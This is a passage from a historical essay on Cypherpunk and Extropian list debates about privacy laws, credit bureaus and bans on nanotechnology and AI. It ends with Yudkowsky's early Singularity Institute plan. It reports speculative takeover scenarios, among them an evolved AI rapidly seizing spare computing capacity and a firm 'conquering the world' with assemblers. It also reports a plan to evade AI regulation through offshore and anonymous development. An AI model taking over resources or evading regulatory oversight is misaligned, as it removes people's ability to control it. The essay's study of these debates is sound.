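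Chaum proposed giving people a different pseudonym for each organisation. A "card computer" the size of a pocket calculator, which its owner could buy or build, would create one pseudonym for the bank, another for the clinic and a third for the shop. If the shop needed proof of a good record at the bank, the card would convert the bank's statement from the bank pseudonym to the shop pseudonym, and neither organisation could tell that both pseudonyms belonged to the same person.

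Messages had to be untraceable too, or the sender's address would reveal the link. In Chaum's example, you are at dinner with two friends, and the waiter says that one of the three of you has already paid. Your friends flip a coin where you can't see it, and each tells you which side came up, except that a friend who has paid names the opposite side. If their answers match, neither of them paid. If the answers differ, one of them did, but you can't tell which, because heads and tails were equally likely. With more people and more coins, the same method hides the sender of a real message, and no amount of computing power can reveal who it was.

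Under Chaum's scheme, companies could keep whatever records they liked, but nobody could combine them into a file on one person, and no legislature had to act. The Cypherpunks adopted both Chaum's concern and his solution. Finney began *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, his article for the Extropians' magazine, with three threats from private companies: databases of credit card purchases, phone companies that used call records for marketing, and banks that photocopied cheques.

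In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes wrote that people could not expect "governments, corporations, or other large, faceless organizations" to grant them privacy out of kindness. He expected these organisations to talk about people because it was to their advantage. He plainly regarded companies as a threat, but he opposed a law against such talk because he thought free speech was even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. Instead, he wanted people to reveal as little as possible, using encryption, remailers and electronic money.

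### The proposal for an American privacy law

In February 1996 a member who worked for a security consultancy tried to persuade others on the list to support a privacy law. In *Fair Credit Reporting Act and Privacy Act*, Frank (1996) argued that encryption helped people living under dictators but in America treated "the symptom, but not the disease". He wanted a law like Germany's that would require businesses to store personal data securely and stop passing it on, and would bar marketers from keeping and circulating databases of people's buying habits, income and property. He also expected the law to spread encryption, since businesses would need it to comply.

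Duncan Frissell objected that such a law would require people to register their computers with the government. He quoted official British guidance that almost anyone who held personal data on a computer had to register, and that failing to do so was a crime punishable by a fine of up to £5,000, or an unlimited fine in the higher courts. He also predicted that prices would rise because buyers and sellers would know less about each other, and that the government would hold more personal information because officials would collect it while enforcing the law.

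Frissell then compared credit agencies to village gossips. The list hated the Communications Decency Act, a new law against indecency online, because it restricted speech, and he thought stopping credit agencies from "gossiping" restricted speech too. He considered the agencies easier to handle, and less intrusive, than the women who once discussed their neighbours while beating cloth on rocks in the stream.

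He was right that gossip could be cruel and that nobody had ever licensed it. But villagers usually knew who was talking about them, could answer back, and knew as much about the gossips as the gossips knew about them. A loan applicant may never have heard of the firm whose file led to the rejection. The law also never left gossip entirely free, since its victims could sue for slander. The Fair Credit Reporting Act shields bureaus from many such suits, so existing law protected them as well as restraining them.

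### May's objections

May enjoyed the comparison and invented a 1914 statute that required gossips to register their "planned speech acts" for $75. But he seriously believed that keeping records is a form of speech. In November 1995 he had written that data privacy laws interfere with the freedom to read and write, to make lists and to enter thoughts into a computer. He thought the Cypherpunks' own mailing list might be illegal in Britain unless somebody filled out the forms and paid the fees. In 1997 he called the Fair Credit Reporting Act unconstitutional. He said he would break it by including newspaper reports of someone's 1985 bankruptcy in "Tim's Credit Evaluation", and he asked why the government could order him to forget.

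May overstated what the Act does. It covers people who regularly assemble such information to supply reports to others, usually for a fee, so he was free to remember someone's bankruptcy and keep a record of it indefinitely. He had a reasonable argument that selling the information is also speech, and American courts have since ruled both for and against that view. In 2001 a federal appeals court let regulators stop TransUnion from selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. Ten years later the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed.

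May's second objection was about enforcement. Whenever he was tempted to think there ought to be a law, he imagined how officials might enforce it against him, and here he pictured someone coming to his door to inspect his hard drives for "unlicensed data". James Donald, another member, likened privacy laws to drug laws, which also need intrusive policing. Bill Stewart argued that a business can prove it keeps a required record by producing it, but can't prove that a forbidden database doesn't exist. A prosecutor would therefore want a warrant for everything, he said, including the encrypted file on somebody's office PC.

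Stewart preferred to replace the Social Security number, which let companies match their files. He suggested giving each taxpayer many tax numbers that only the government could connect. This was close to Chaum's idea, except that the state could still link each person's records.

The enforcement objection is strong against Frank, who wanted to forbid whole kinds of database, but much weaker against Tim Philp, a Canadian who argued for a narrower law in the same thread. Philp wanted a right to sue a company that released his data, with no registration or inspections. He expected the threat of civil and criminal penalties to make companies careful, and compared this to environmental law, which everyone expected corporations to obey. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already worked partly this way, since people could take a bureau to court and nobody had to search home computers. Philp also wanted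 any government agency that released his information to pay compensation.

The weakness of Philp's plan was that victims could sue only after finding out who had leaked their information. Mats Bergstrom, a Swedish member, had told the list that people who illegally combined databases in Sweden ran very little risk of being caught. In the *Cyphernomicon*, his guide to the list, May reported that John Gilmore often joined groups under slightly different versions of his name to see which of them sold it to mailing lists. May presented this as self-help that made privacy laws unnecessary, but it would also have partly solved the problem with Philp's plan by giving victims strong evidence of who had leaked their information.

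Philp had said at one point that he was thinking of corporations, not private individuals. May replied that a law with a size threshold would push record-keeping onto "a raft of smaller, linked entities", and officials would then have to prosecute people for consulting illegal data banks. That is a good objection to a law that covers only big companies, but Philp answered that he had never really meant to limit it to them. He cared about the purpose for which someone had handed over the information. He wanted to buy a hockey glove with a credit card without landing on the mailing list of every sporting goods business in North America. A company couldn't avoid such a rule by subcontracting, because passing the data on would already break it.

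May's fallback argument was that the bureaus would move offshore, like his Caribbean seller of lawyers' records. In *Crypto Anarchy* he had imagined a "credit data haven" that would keep records of rent problems from 1975, divorce settlements and private investigators' findings for ever. The law professor Froomkin (1996) took a similar possibility seriously in *Flood Control on the Information Ocean*. Froomkin thought governments could regulate a few large bureaus but might lose control once data was spread over many computers and countries.

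This has not happened to credit reporting so far. The same three bureaus still dominate the American business (TRW's is now called Experian), and the Act still applies to them. Most of their customers are lenders that have offices and assets in the United States and a lot to lose by using an illegal source.

### Marc Rotenberg and privacy by contract

In the November 1995 post, May wrote that he was surprised that "several people on this list" supported data privacy laws. He did not name them, and it is impossible to tell how large a minority they were. His most prominent opponent was Marc Rotenberg, the director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington group that had fought Clipper and defended online anonymity. In May 1997 Rotenberg told CNN that Congress should look into how senders of junk e-mail built their databases. May attacked him on the list under the heading "Rotenberg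 as the Uber Enemy" and concluded that "these people are NOT our allies".

Rotenberg wanted laws to protect privacy and a federal office to argue for it. He believed that if Congress had created the office proposed in 1991, the government would have found it much harder to push Clipper. If he was right, opponents of state surveillance had a reason to want another government agency. His account also suggests that companies were not dependable allies. American industry had done a great deal to defeat Clipper, but at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, where Rotenberg had spent a year working on encryption policy, he said business representatives "quietly backed" the American plan while European officials argued against key escrow.

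His faith in a privacy office was probably too strong. May pointed to the near-total ban on encryption in France, which had had a data protection authority since 1978. A list member who knew German law agreed that privacy officials would not prevent key escrow, and mentioned a German professor who saw no problem with escrow if a privacy commissioner inspected the agents holding the keys. This member put more trust in Germany's Constitutional Court, and reported that it had ruled that citizens need protection from both an omniscient state and "omniscient business".

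Rotenberg also had a good answer to the argument about speech. In 1987 a Washington newspaper had published a list of the videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Rotenberg thought the paper must be free to print the list, but that Congress could still forbid video stores to disclose customers' records without consent, as it did in 1988. May replied that a store didn't need to know its customers' names if they left a large enough deposit. That would work for videos but not for doctors, who, as Philp pointed out, need accurate records to treat their patients.

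The two men disagreed most deeply about contracts. When Rotenberg asked for examples of contracts that protected privacy, May listed lenders, stockbrokers, publishers, lawyers and his former employer, Intel. He wrote that his broker knew he would not remain a broker for long if he betrayed a client. Yet May admitted in the same message that he had never checked whether his own brokerage account, then 22 years old, came with any such promise, and didn't know how to.

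Rotenberg answered that almost none of these protections came from specific, negotiated contracts. He wrote that people who get into a car expect the brakes to work and do not bargain over how well. May's admission supports him, because a broker gains little by offering better privacy terms if even a customer as attentive as May doesn't know the current ones. Froomkin also thought that most people could not contract for privacy on affordable terms, but he expected anonymity to be their main defence, which was closer to May's view than to Rotenberg's.

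May took freedom of contract very far. Rotenberg had asked whether people really wanted to negotiate with phone companies over the sale of their conversations. May had no objection to a company offering cheaper calls in exchange for the right to sell what customers said, though he expected it to fail. Gmail later succeeded with a fairly similar arrangement. The service was free and attracted an enormous number of users, and for years Google scanned their messages to choose advertisements, though it didn't sell the messages themselves.

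### States coerce, but customers can leave

Declan McCullagh, a journalist who defended Rotenberg's group as a frequent ally, stated the principle behind most of the opposition to privacy laws. He wrote that "the state has unique powers of coercion", so there should be strict limits on what it collects. But because nobody is forced to visit a website, he was coming to think that privacy from companies is a preference that a market can satisfy, not a universal right. Paul Bradley, an anarchist, denied that there was any right to privacy. He argued that someone who uses freely available information about you has not used violence against you and so has committed no crime.

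May applied the same reasoning to conduct he disliked. In August 1996 he called it distasteful that someone's speeches and internet posts might harm their "security rating", but he saw nothing illegal in it as long as private players kept and used the ratings.

These members had therefore considered private power and decided that it called for a different response. That supports part of the second premise of the inheritance claim. May and his allies were suspicious of firms but opposed legal control over them, while a minority on the list shared the suspicion and would have accepted legal control. The evidence is about the Cypherpunks, though, and little of it apart from Finney's article concerns the Extropians.

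The principle is right about coercion, since Equifax can't put anyone in prison. But an organisation can have a great deal of power over people without using force. Gandy argued in *Legitimate Business Interest* that computer networks were shifting power from individuals to the large organisations they dealt with. Whether this matters depends largely on how easily people can stop dealing with those organisations.

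Customers can't easily leave a company that has no competitors, and in 1997 most American households still had only one local phone company to choose from. Allen, another opponent of Philp's plan, replied that the government was to blame for such monopolies and that people could do without credit cards. He had a point about the phone companies, whose monopolies regulators had long protected, but their customers still had no alternative. Philp thought living without credit or health insurance was too great a sacrifice for most people. Frissell instead suggested saving up for a secured credit card, renting a mailing address and lying when asked for information, though lying to a health insurer can void the policy.

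May's guide predicted that credit card companies that protected privacy would "likely spring up" if there was demand for them. By October 1996 he was less hopeful about one version, a "Privacy Card" some members had discussed that would not report detailed transactions to the big three bureaus. May wrote that the cost of launching a new type of card would be prohibitive, so the plan needed one of the existing card companies, and he knew nobody would take it on. Members had also discussed a "Cypherpunks Credit Union" at several meetings in 1993, but nobody had built it. A supporter of markets could say, probably correctly, that too few people wanted these products, but that leaves the people who did want them with very little choice.

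Borrowers cannot leave a credit bureau as dissatisfied customers might, because the bureau's customers are lenders. A borrower can choose a lender but not the bureau the lender reports to. Stewart had described a TRW file as information that people "voluntarily released to somebody". Ted (1996) replied in *bullshit* that most of a typical file had not been released voluntarily, because the bureaus derived it from people's behaviour or assembled it from many small disclosures. He proposed flooding the databases with invented people, arguing that Congress would find it hard to outlaw fiction.

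May gave the harshest example in 1994, when he defended data havens that would record who had terminal diseases, so that he could avoid lending money to "Joe-who-has-AIDS". He conceded that this might not be fair to Joe, "but it's my money". Joe has no contract with the haven and may not know it exists. In *Data havens*, John (1994) responded that such private collections were already common at banks, large law firms and security companies such as Kroll, and that most escaped government regulation.

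May could fairly say that newspapers and biographers also write about people who never agreed to it, and that a law broad enough to stop every unwanted file would stop them too. Philp's rule avoids most of that problem because it binds whoever received the information in confidence, but it would not cover a file compiled entirely from public sources. The harm to people who aren't customers can be large. In 2017 hackers stole Equifax's records on about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company. Defending firms on the ground that customers are free to leave does not address harm to people who don't use their products, which advanced AI could also cause.

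The principle also assumes that companies' files and the government's files are separate. Swire (1999) wrote in *Financial Privacy and the Theory of High-Tech Government Surveillance* that, for companies operating in the United States, anything in private hands is "only a subpoena away from the government". In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that bank customers have no constitutional right to keep their bank's records from investigators. O'Connell (1996) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* story *New FBI Access To Credit Files Raises Concern* that the FBI could now get key information from a person's credit file without asking a judge. Someone posted the story anonymously to the Cypherpunks in March 1996.

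In October 1996 May remarked that the government had got access to the credit card databases "decades ago". Someone who feared only the state therefore had a strong reason to limit what companies stored. May accepted this reason, and his answer was to use cash, pseudonyms and encryption.

Frissell's warning applies here too, since a badly designed privacy law could give officials more data than it kept from them. But a law that only required companies to delete old records would leave the police with less to demand and protect people who never learned to use a remailer. May saw any such rule as an order to forget, and he looked forward to "monkeywrenching these do-gooder laws".

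## Dangerous technology and government bans on the Extropians list

The Extropians also discussed technologies that might kill everyone. The victim of a credit bureau's mistake can sue, but after such a disaster nobody would be left to sue or switch to a competitor. Libertarians who took that possibility seriously had better reason than usual to consider a government ban.

Extropians gave most of their attention to molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. An assembler that escaped and kept copying itself might consume the living world, an accident people called grey goo.

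In November 1996, ten days after his earliest known post, Yudkowsky asked list members how they would like a United Nations ban on all research into nanotechnology, AI and intelligence amplification, and warned that it could happen "if we get careless with our memes". Another member doubted that a ban would stop countries from working in secret. Yudkowsky replied that secrecy would make grey goo or a "nano-dictatorship" substantially more likely, and that six thousand people died for every hour of delay. Roughly that many people die each hour worldwide from all causes, so he was assuming that the technology would prevent most deaths.

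### The Principle of Nonsuppression

On 1 September 1999 Edwin Evans told the list that he saw a lot of risk of governments abusing nanotechnology, but a bigger danger from individuals and other organisations. He feared individuals most, then small organisations, then large ones, because there were so many of them and they differed so much. Some governments, he argued, had been able to destroy the world for many years and had not yet done so. Evans was afraid of the wide access to powerful tools that May had wanted.

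Evans also doubted Drexler's proposed defence, an "active shield" of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. He compared it to huge software spread over many computers, and thought that nobody knew how to make such software reliable and that a single serious bug could kill everyone. He therefore wouldn't "rail against" a ban on developing or selling assemblers, or even on selling atomic force microscopes, which can image and move single atoms. Because the research took a lot of money and organisation, he thought a ban might work well enough to postpone the disaster, and that a ban would be harder to impose later.

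Yudkowsky (1999) answered within two hours in *Principle of Nonsuppression*. He put Evans's question beside a passage from the website of another member, den Otter, which recommended monitoring AI research and curbing it "if necessary". His maxim was "Trying to suppress a dangerous technology only inflicts more damage." He was "still running the numbers", and suggested only that "Nonsuppression", or at least "non-initiation of suppression", might belong among the principles of people working towards the Singularity. The latter, weaker wording resembles the libertarian rule against initiating force.

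Yudkowsky expected the suppression of one technology to lead to the suppression of others. If den Otter's allies got AI regulated, he might have to push for rules on nanotechnology, and while the two sides sabotaged each other, something would kill them both. He also expected politicians to go further than lobbyists wanted, so that anyone who asked for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". That would leave the field to "renegade states and criminals". Iraq might get nanotechnology before the United States, and an AI project would have to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction".

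In this argument, the American government is an unfit regulator, and the state that might cause a catastrophe is foreign. Yudkowsky did not mind the public watching an AI project, and he objected that a ban would make this impossible.

Den Otter replied with the counterexample of nuclear weapons. He thought stopping their spread had been a great idea, and that without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". He added that "Stupid as they may be, big governments do offer fairly good stability, on average." Yudkowsky then narrowed his claim. He said that suppressing the creation of a technology did more harm than good, but that he was "fully in favor" of suppressing its proliferation.

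Den Otter was not asking for legislation, though. He doubted that a ban was likely, because too much money was at stake. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant "like with strong encryption", which the government had restricted at great cost to industry. He was using the Cypherpunks' fight as evidence in an argument about catastrophe, but it was weak evidence for his side, since two weeks later the Clinton administration announced that it would drop most of its export controls on encryption.

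The best objection to Evans was that a ban would be hard to enforce. Robert Bradbury pointed out that uranium mines and rockets are hard to hide, whereas biotechnology and nanotechnology need little space or material and get cheaper every year. He had heard of scientists in Moscow who had assembled an atomic force microscope during Russia's financial collapse. Eugene Leitl answered that anyone could build one from about $2,000 of hardware. People could therefore get around a ban on selling the microscopes by building their own. But an assembler is much harder to build than a microscope, and nobody has built one since. Evans could still have been right that the later steps would need a large organisation.

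Yudkowsky thought AI would be even harder to police. In another post that day, he wrote that all anyone needed to speed up AI was "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind". He hoped that hundreds or thousands of volunteer efforts could combine. Like May's phase change, this picture did not include a large private laboratory, so he did not have to decide whether to trust one.

### A company that conquers the world

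Yudkowsky did trust one company, Zyvex, at least for the sake of argument. It was a private Texas firm that hoped to build assemblers. Once it had them, he wrote, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get assemblers. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. He argued that if the "good guys" declined to conquer the world each time a powerful weapon appeared, a bad guy would eventually conquer it instead. However, he doubted that Zyvex had the resources.

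A member who signed his posts as Mark and worked for a chip designer said his greatest fear about the future was "control freaks" like Yudkowsky and den Otter. He accused them of wanting a "global surveillance utopia" run by the good guys. He also thought they were badly wrong about the speed of progress, since software lagged years behind the chips his employer already made.

Den Otter didn't want anyone to conquer the world either. He wouldn't trust even the United States with absolute power, because he thought the country would probably turn into "a very nasty dictatorship". He thought Zyvex had little chance of conquering the world unless it used its nanotechnology to build an AI, in which case the AI would be the one to conquer it. His own plan was to persuade scientists to abandon dangerous work and to take unspecified "drastic measures" against those who refused.

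Yudkowsky defended himself by explaining where he thought libertarianism stopped working. Ordinary violence, he argued, has "a stable Libertarian solution", in which everyone keeps the ability to fight and they all gang up on anyone who attacks first. With nanotechnology, the first attacker might wipe out everyone else before they could respond, so he thought whoever got it first had a duty to stop it spreading "by any means necessary". He said he wanted no other power from nanotechnology and would much rather have AI, which would make global surveillance unnecessary.

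He did not say what would stop Zyvex from abusing its power once it had beaten everyone else. This serious omission supports the inheritance claim's premise about unexamined private developers. But he would also have supported a government conquering the world with nuclear weapons. His concern was whether the conqueror was good, and he gave no test for judging that of either a company or a government.

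Yudkowsky did not generally trust executives. A few days later he discussed infallible lie detectors, which he put in the same class of threat as nanotechnology because they would strengthen every kind of authority. If the public ever turned them on the powerful, he expected most members of Congress, senior bureaucrats "and corporate executives" to lose their jobs. He guessed that these people would band together and use the machines to enforce a dictatorship.

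Bradbury went further in accepting collective control. Ian Goddard, another member, had argued that Extropians must hold strictly to private property or the powerful would use technology to subordinate everyone else. Bradbury replied that strict private property would let a "deranged" individual take over, since ordinary people were no match for "genius level megalomaniacs". He said he would pool his resources with his fellow citizens against the next Stalin or Hitler, even if he did not own the result. He specified "external" control, which need not mean central, so he may have wanted something short of a state.

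### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

The argument reached a much larger audience when *Wired* published Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in its April 2000 issue. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research in the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He accepted that relinquishment would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

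Joy also blamed business. He wrote that governments had developed the great weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but that companies under pressure to profit and compete were doing almost all the work on the new technologies. His argument gave readers a direct reason to discuss private developers.

On 15 March, Trei (2000), who worked for the encryption company RSA Security, sent the Cypherpunks and others a message titled *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*. He told readers to take Joy's article seriously, since Joy was no "nut". But he also called it "manna from heaven to those who would further centralize and tighten control over people", and predicted that they would use it against privacy and anonymity.

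An early reply on the Extropians list, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, said that Extropians would not want grey goo but accepted that humanity might become "altogether nonbiological". Some, like Hans Moravec, could even accept robots replacing humans entirely, so they did not see part of what Joy wanted to prevent as a disaster.

More published his answer to Joy in May 2000. *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000) announced it to the press and the list, with Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More among its supporters. The Extropians' annoyance with Joy lasted. Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, a report from their fifth conference, remarked that nothing could be better calculated to irritate them than Joy's vision of technology.

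More's reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to it and that nobody could stop "all companies, all governments, all hidden groups" from continuing the research. If only responsible people gave it up, they would be disarming themselves. Meanwhile, billions would go on dying of disease and old age, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". More added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he also valued knowledge and progress.

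Kurzweil, an inventor whose conversation had first alarmed Joy, shared more of Joy's fears. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) thought the dangers were real and objected only that the proposed remedy was too broad. He argued that banning a whole field such as nanotechnology would push it underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. A skeptic would object that people can restore a computer from a backup, but Kurzweil replied that society would defend itself far more vigorously against something that could kill.

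### Would a ban need a totalitarian state?

Neither published reply makes this argument fully. More wrote that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", and mentioned that earlier rulers had suppressed knowledge through book-burning and state control of science. But he said he was leaving for a separate response the case that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control.

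Kurzweil's essay contains no such argument. He wanted "oversight by regulatory bodies" and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations", and presented the dispute over giving police a way into encrypted messages as a matter of balancing privacy against protection. These views would have appalled May. Kurzweil was blunter in a debate at Carnegie Mellon, according to a newspaper account reprinted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. He said that preventing what Joy feared would basically mean stopping all technological development, and that this would likely require militaristic state control. By 2005, he was making the argument in print, in *The Singularity Is Near*.

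*Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) reproduces a letter to *Wired* in which Vinge wrote that "Categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad." If the police need advanced surveillance or nanotechnology to catch people developing nanotechnology, then someone still has the dangerous tools, and everyone else has lost the means to resist. Not every ban has this problem, since inspectors can look for a germ warfare plant without owning one. The member who copied the letter to the list was disappointed that most of the 85 responses *Wired* printed were favourable to Joy.

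Vinge had long doubted that prohibition would work. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a country forbidding it would merely ensure that somebody else got it first. His novel *The Peace War* (1984) shows what might happen if a ban succeeded. The villains, who work at a weapons laboratory, discover an impenetrable force field, use it to disarm every government, and rule as the Peace Authority. They end war, then suppress any research that might threaten them. This is very close to what Yudkowsky proposed for Zyvex.

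Drexler had described the danger from ordinary governments in *Engines of Creation*. He observed that even brutal states have needed people as workers and soldiers, which gives them some reason to keep their subjects alive. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need them, and could watch everyone cheaply or kill them. This would be deliberate misuse of machines that worked perfectly, so more careful laboratory work would not prevent it. Yet Drexler did not oppose all control of nanotechnology. In *They Haven't Got a Clue*, the engineer Keith Henson wrote that Drexler had made a strong case for control, and that most readers assumed a government would do the controlling. Henson had little hope of that, because he thought governments were no more intelligent than the officials and politicians who made the decisions.

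An anonymous contributor proposed using the Cypherpunks' tools to make bans impossible. In February 2001 Yudkowsky had told the list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but his remedies unworkable. The contributor warned in *Re: Bill Joy again* that people would try unworkable remedies anyway, and suggested eroding "all centralized control structures" with encryption, digital cash and smart contracts to take away "the main weapon of the Luddites". The contributor immediately had doubts, because basic research depended on government grants and eroding the state might destroy that funding along with the regulators.

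More and Kurzweil did not answer Joy's complaint about companies. Competition had alarmed Joy, but Kurzweil cited it as a reason no ban would hold, since giving up the technology would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". More advised humanity to "embrace and extend" intelligent machines, as Microsoft did with innovations, a month after a federal judge had ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Both men had good reason to discuss private power and did not. This omission is the kind of evidence the inheritance claim needs, but it comes from only two replies, and Kurzweil, at least, wanted regulators.

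### The Foresight guidelines

More and Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead of a ban. Researchers would give up particular dangerous designs and continue with the rest. Their main example was the guidelines that the Foresight Institute had drawn up after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Nanotechnologists who accepted them would not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment.

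Engineers had several ways to keep self-replicating machines from reproducing in the wild. Drexler suggested machines that would stop working without an ingredient not normally found in nature. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, proposed a "broadcast architecture". His machines would receive their instructions for reproduction from a central source instead of carrying them internally, as a living cell does in its DNA, so a machine that escaped and lost contact could not reproduce. Kurzweil thought this could make nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in one respect, although tiny machines might also be stronger than any germ.

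These are sensible protections against an accident, but they do much less about the person Evans feared, who sets out to build something lethal and has no reason to follow a guideline. More admitted that "Less cautious or less benevolent developers" would refuse, and concluded that open societies had to develop the technology faster to have defences ready. The alternative to a ban therefore included a race, and its safety depended on the right side winning. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Merkle were still dealing with the claim that assemblers were too dangerous to design, and they took it up before any other argument against the work.

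The guidelines show that these writers also expected private companies to cause accidents, and wrote rules to prevent them. But the rules were voluntary, and Merkle went to work for Zyvex in 1999, so the rules would have applied to some of the people recommending them.

### Yudkowsky's comparison of risks

By 2001 Leitl, who had earlier dismissed the idea of banning microscopes, wanted to slow AI down. He said he didn't need to be certain of disaster to think that building a rapidly growing machine with its own agenda was a "monumentally bad idea". He said Joy was "right on the money" and that people should "just hold the horses until we're ready".

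Yudkowsky replied on 30 April that nobody could eliminate existential risks entirely, a term he took from Bostrom, who would soon include a repressive world government among them. The sensible aim was to make the total risk as small as possible. He accused Joy of an "emotional intolerance" of such risks, which would lead someone to prefer a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to a certain 20 per cent risk. The total risk of the first option is

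(0.01 × 0) + (0.99 × 0.60) = 0.594, or 59.4 per cent.

That is almost three times the risk of the second option, so anyone trying to survive should take the 20 per cent risk. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumed figures, which Yudkowsky gave as illustrations, not estimates. Changing the figures shows which one matters most.

| Chance that slowing down removes the risk | Risk if it fails | Total risk, against 20% for going ahead |
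|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 59.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Two in three | 60% | 20% |
| 1% | 20% | 19.8% |

If a failed attempt to slow down triples the danger, the attempt needs more than a two-in-three chance of success to be worthwhile. If failure leaves the danger where it was, trying to slow down is slightly better than going ahead, even with a 1 per cent chance of success. The comparison therefore depends on the premise that a failed attempt makes things much worse.

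Yudkowsky held the premise because he thought "rogue factions" would create AI or nanotechnology in secret. He referred Leitl to the longer case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and wanted an equally detailed explanation of why slowing down would reduce risk before he would accept it. That request was fair, but attributing Joy's view to emotion was less so, because Joy did not believe that relinquishment would raise the risk to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky's own rule allows someone who thinks a delay makes people safer to support one.

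The comparison also leaves out that Leitl was asking for a delay, which could reduce the risk without removing it. If a delay had an even chance of halving a 20 per cent risk and otherwise changed nothing, the overall risk would fall to 15 per cent.

The next day, Leitl explained why he thought a delay would help. He expected hardware to improve much faster than software, leaving a worldwide network of powerful, badly used computers. Someone might then breed an AI by artificial evolution and release it, deliberately or by accident, and it would take over the spare capacity very quickly. People could protect themselves by copying their brains into software, but he thought this was much harder than building an AI, and a delay would let them catch up. Leitl admitted that the first people to be copied might not wait for everyone else, in which case "we're dead meat, too".

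Sandberg questioned the hidden assumption that AI would improve in one sudden jump. If hardware progress slowed for a while, companies would have a strong incentive to write better software, which would gradually use up the spare capacity. If Sandberg was right, Leitl's reason for delay is weaker. Yudkowsky's fear of secret projects is also weaker, because a small group would be less likely to leap ahead of everyone else.

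Leitl did not say who should hold back AI development. Members had argued about that the previous October, when Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, told the list that there would probably be no "Turing Police" to track down all the AIs that hackers and scientists would create within twenty years at most. James Rogers, quoted in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, thought developers could limit an AI's computing resources until safeguards were ready, and that the limited AI would still be extraordinarily useful. Finney would not rule out a police force, noting that AI researchers had a record of over-optimism and that superhuman AI could easily take longer than Atkins predicted. It did take longer, which gave governments more time to create such a force if they wanted one.

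## Regulation and private developers in the Singularity Institute's early writings

The Singularity Institute was about three months old when Atkins said he doubted that there would ever be a Turing Police. Its research fellow, Yudkowsky, did not want one, and he gave his reasons in two long documents, *The Plan to Singularity* and *Creating Friendly AI*. These show whom he thought dangerous better than his list posts do, because he wrote them at length as plans for an organisation. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, accused him of overlooking the companies and governments that would own the AI, and Yudkowsky's reply also survives.

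### The plan for an AI industry

In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan to the Extropians on New Year's Day, with a target date of 2010. He was in a hurry because he wanted a smarter-than-human AI to exist before armies had nanotechnology weapons. He thought "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, was far more likely than grey goo and more deadly. In case the AI came too late, he proposed designing space stations in advance so that some people would survive.

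Yudkowsky doubted that one team could build the AI in time, so he planned to start an industry. The new institute would run an open-source project, whose code anyone could read, use and improve, and companies would sell products built on it. The first products would be modest tools to help programmers write software and find mistakes. He put information technology at half of all American capital spending, so he expected any tool that brought real savings to attract companies, which would add their improvements to the shared code. In the last stage, the institute would turn the best version into a "seed AI", an AI able to redesign itself until it was far smarter than people.

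He counted "no interference from politicians" among his ideal conditions, and he told supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He thought some laws might be inconvenient enough to push the project to Australia or, if necessary, China, so the project should keep copies of its work in several countries. If the government banned AI completely, contributors might have to go underground and send in their code anonymously, using PGP. In the meantime he suggested promoting encryption "whether governments like it or not". He had a similar plan for patents. If a court stopped the institute from distributing some part of the software, anonymous programmers overseas would write it and each user's computer would download it automatically. The institute would supply only a digital signature to show that nobody had tampered with the code.

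May would have recognised Yudkowsky's distrust of government. Yudkowsky expected little sense from legislators, and he imagined that if the industry set up its own board to judge software patents, officials would complain about losing authority "they were too dumb to use responsibly". But he was not planning for a world without the state. He wanted honest police to protect the project in case its opponents turned violent, and he valued encryption because it might help him finish the AI.

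He distrusted some companies too. Half joking, he called software vendors "the Evil Ones" and "the dark forces", because they might sell incompatible versions of his programming language and lock customers in. He worried mostly that vendors would cause delay, and he proposed designing the language so that the project could absorb any vendor's additions. He also worried that very rapid automation would cause mass unemployment, and suggested speeding up educational AI first.

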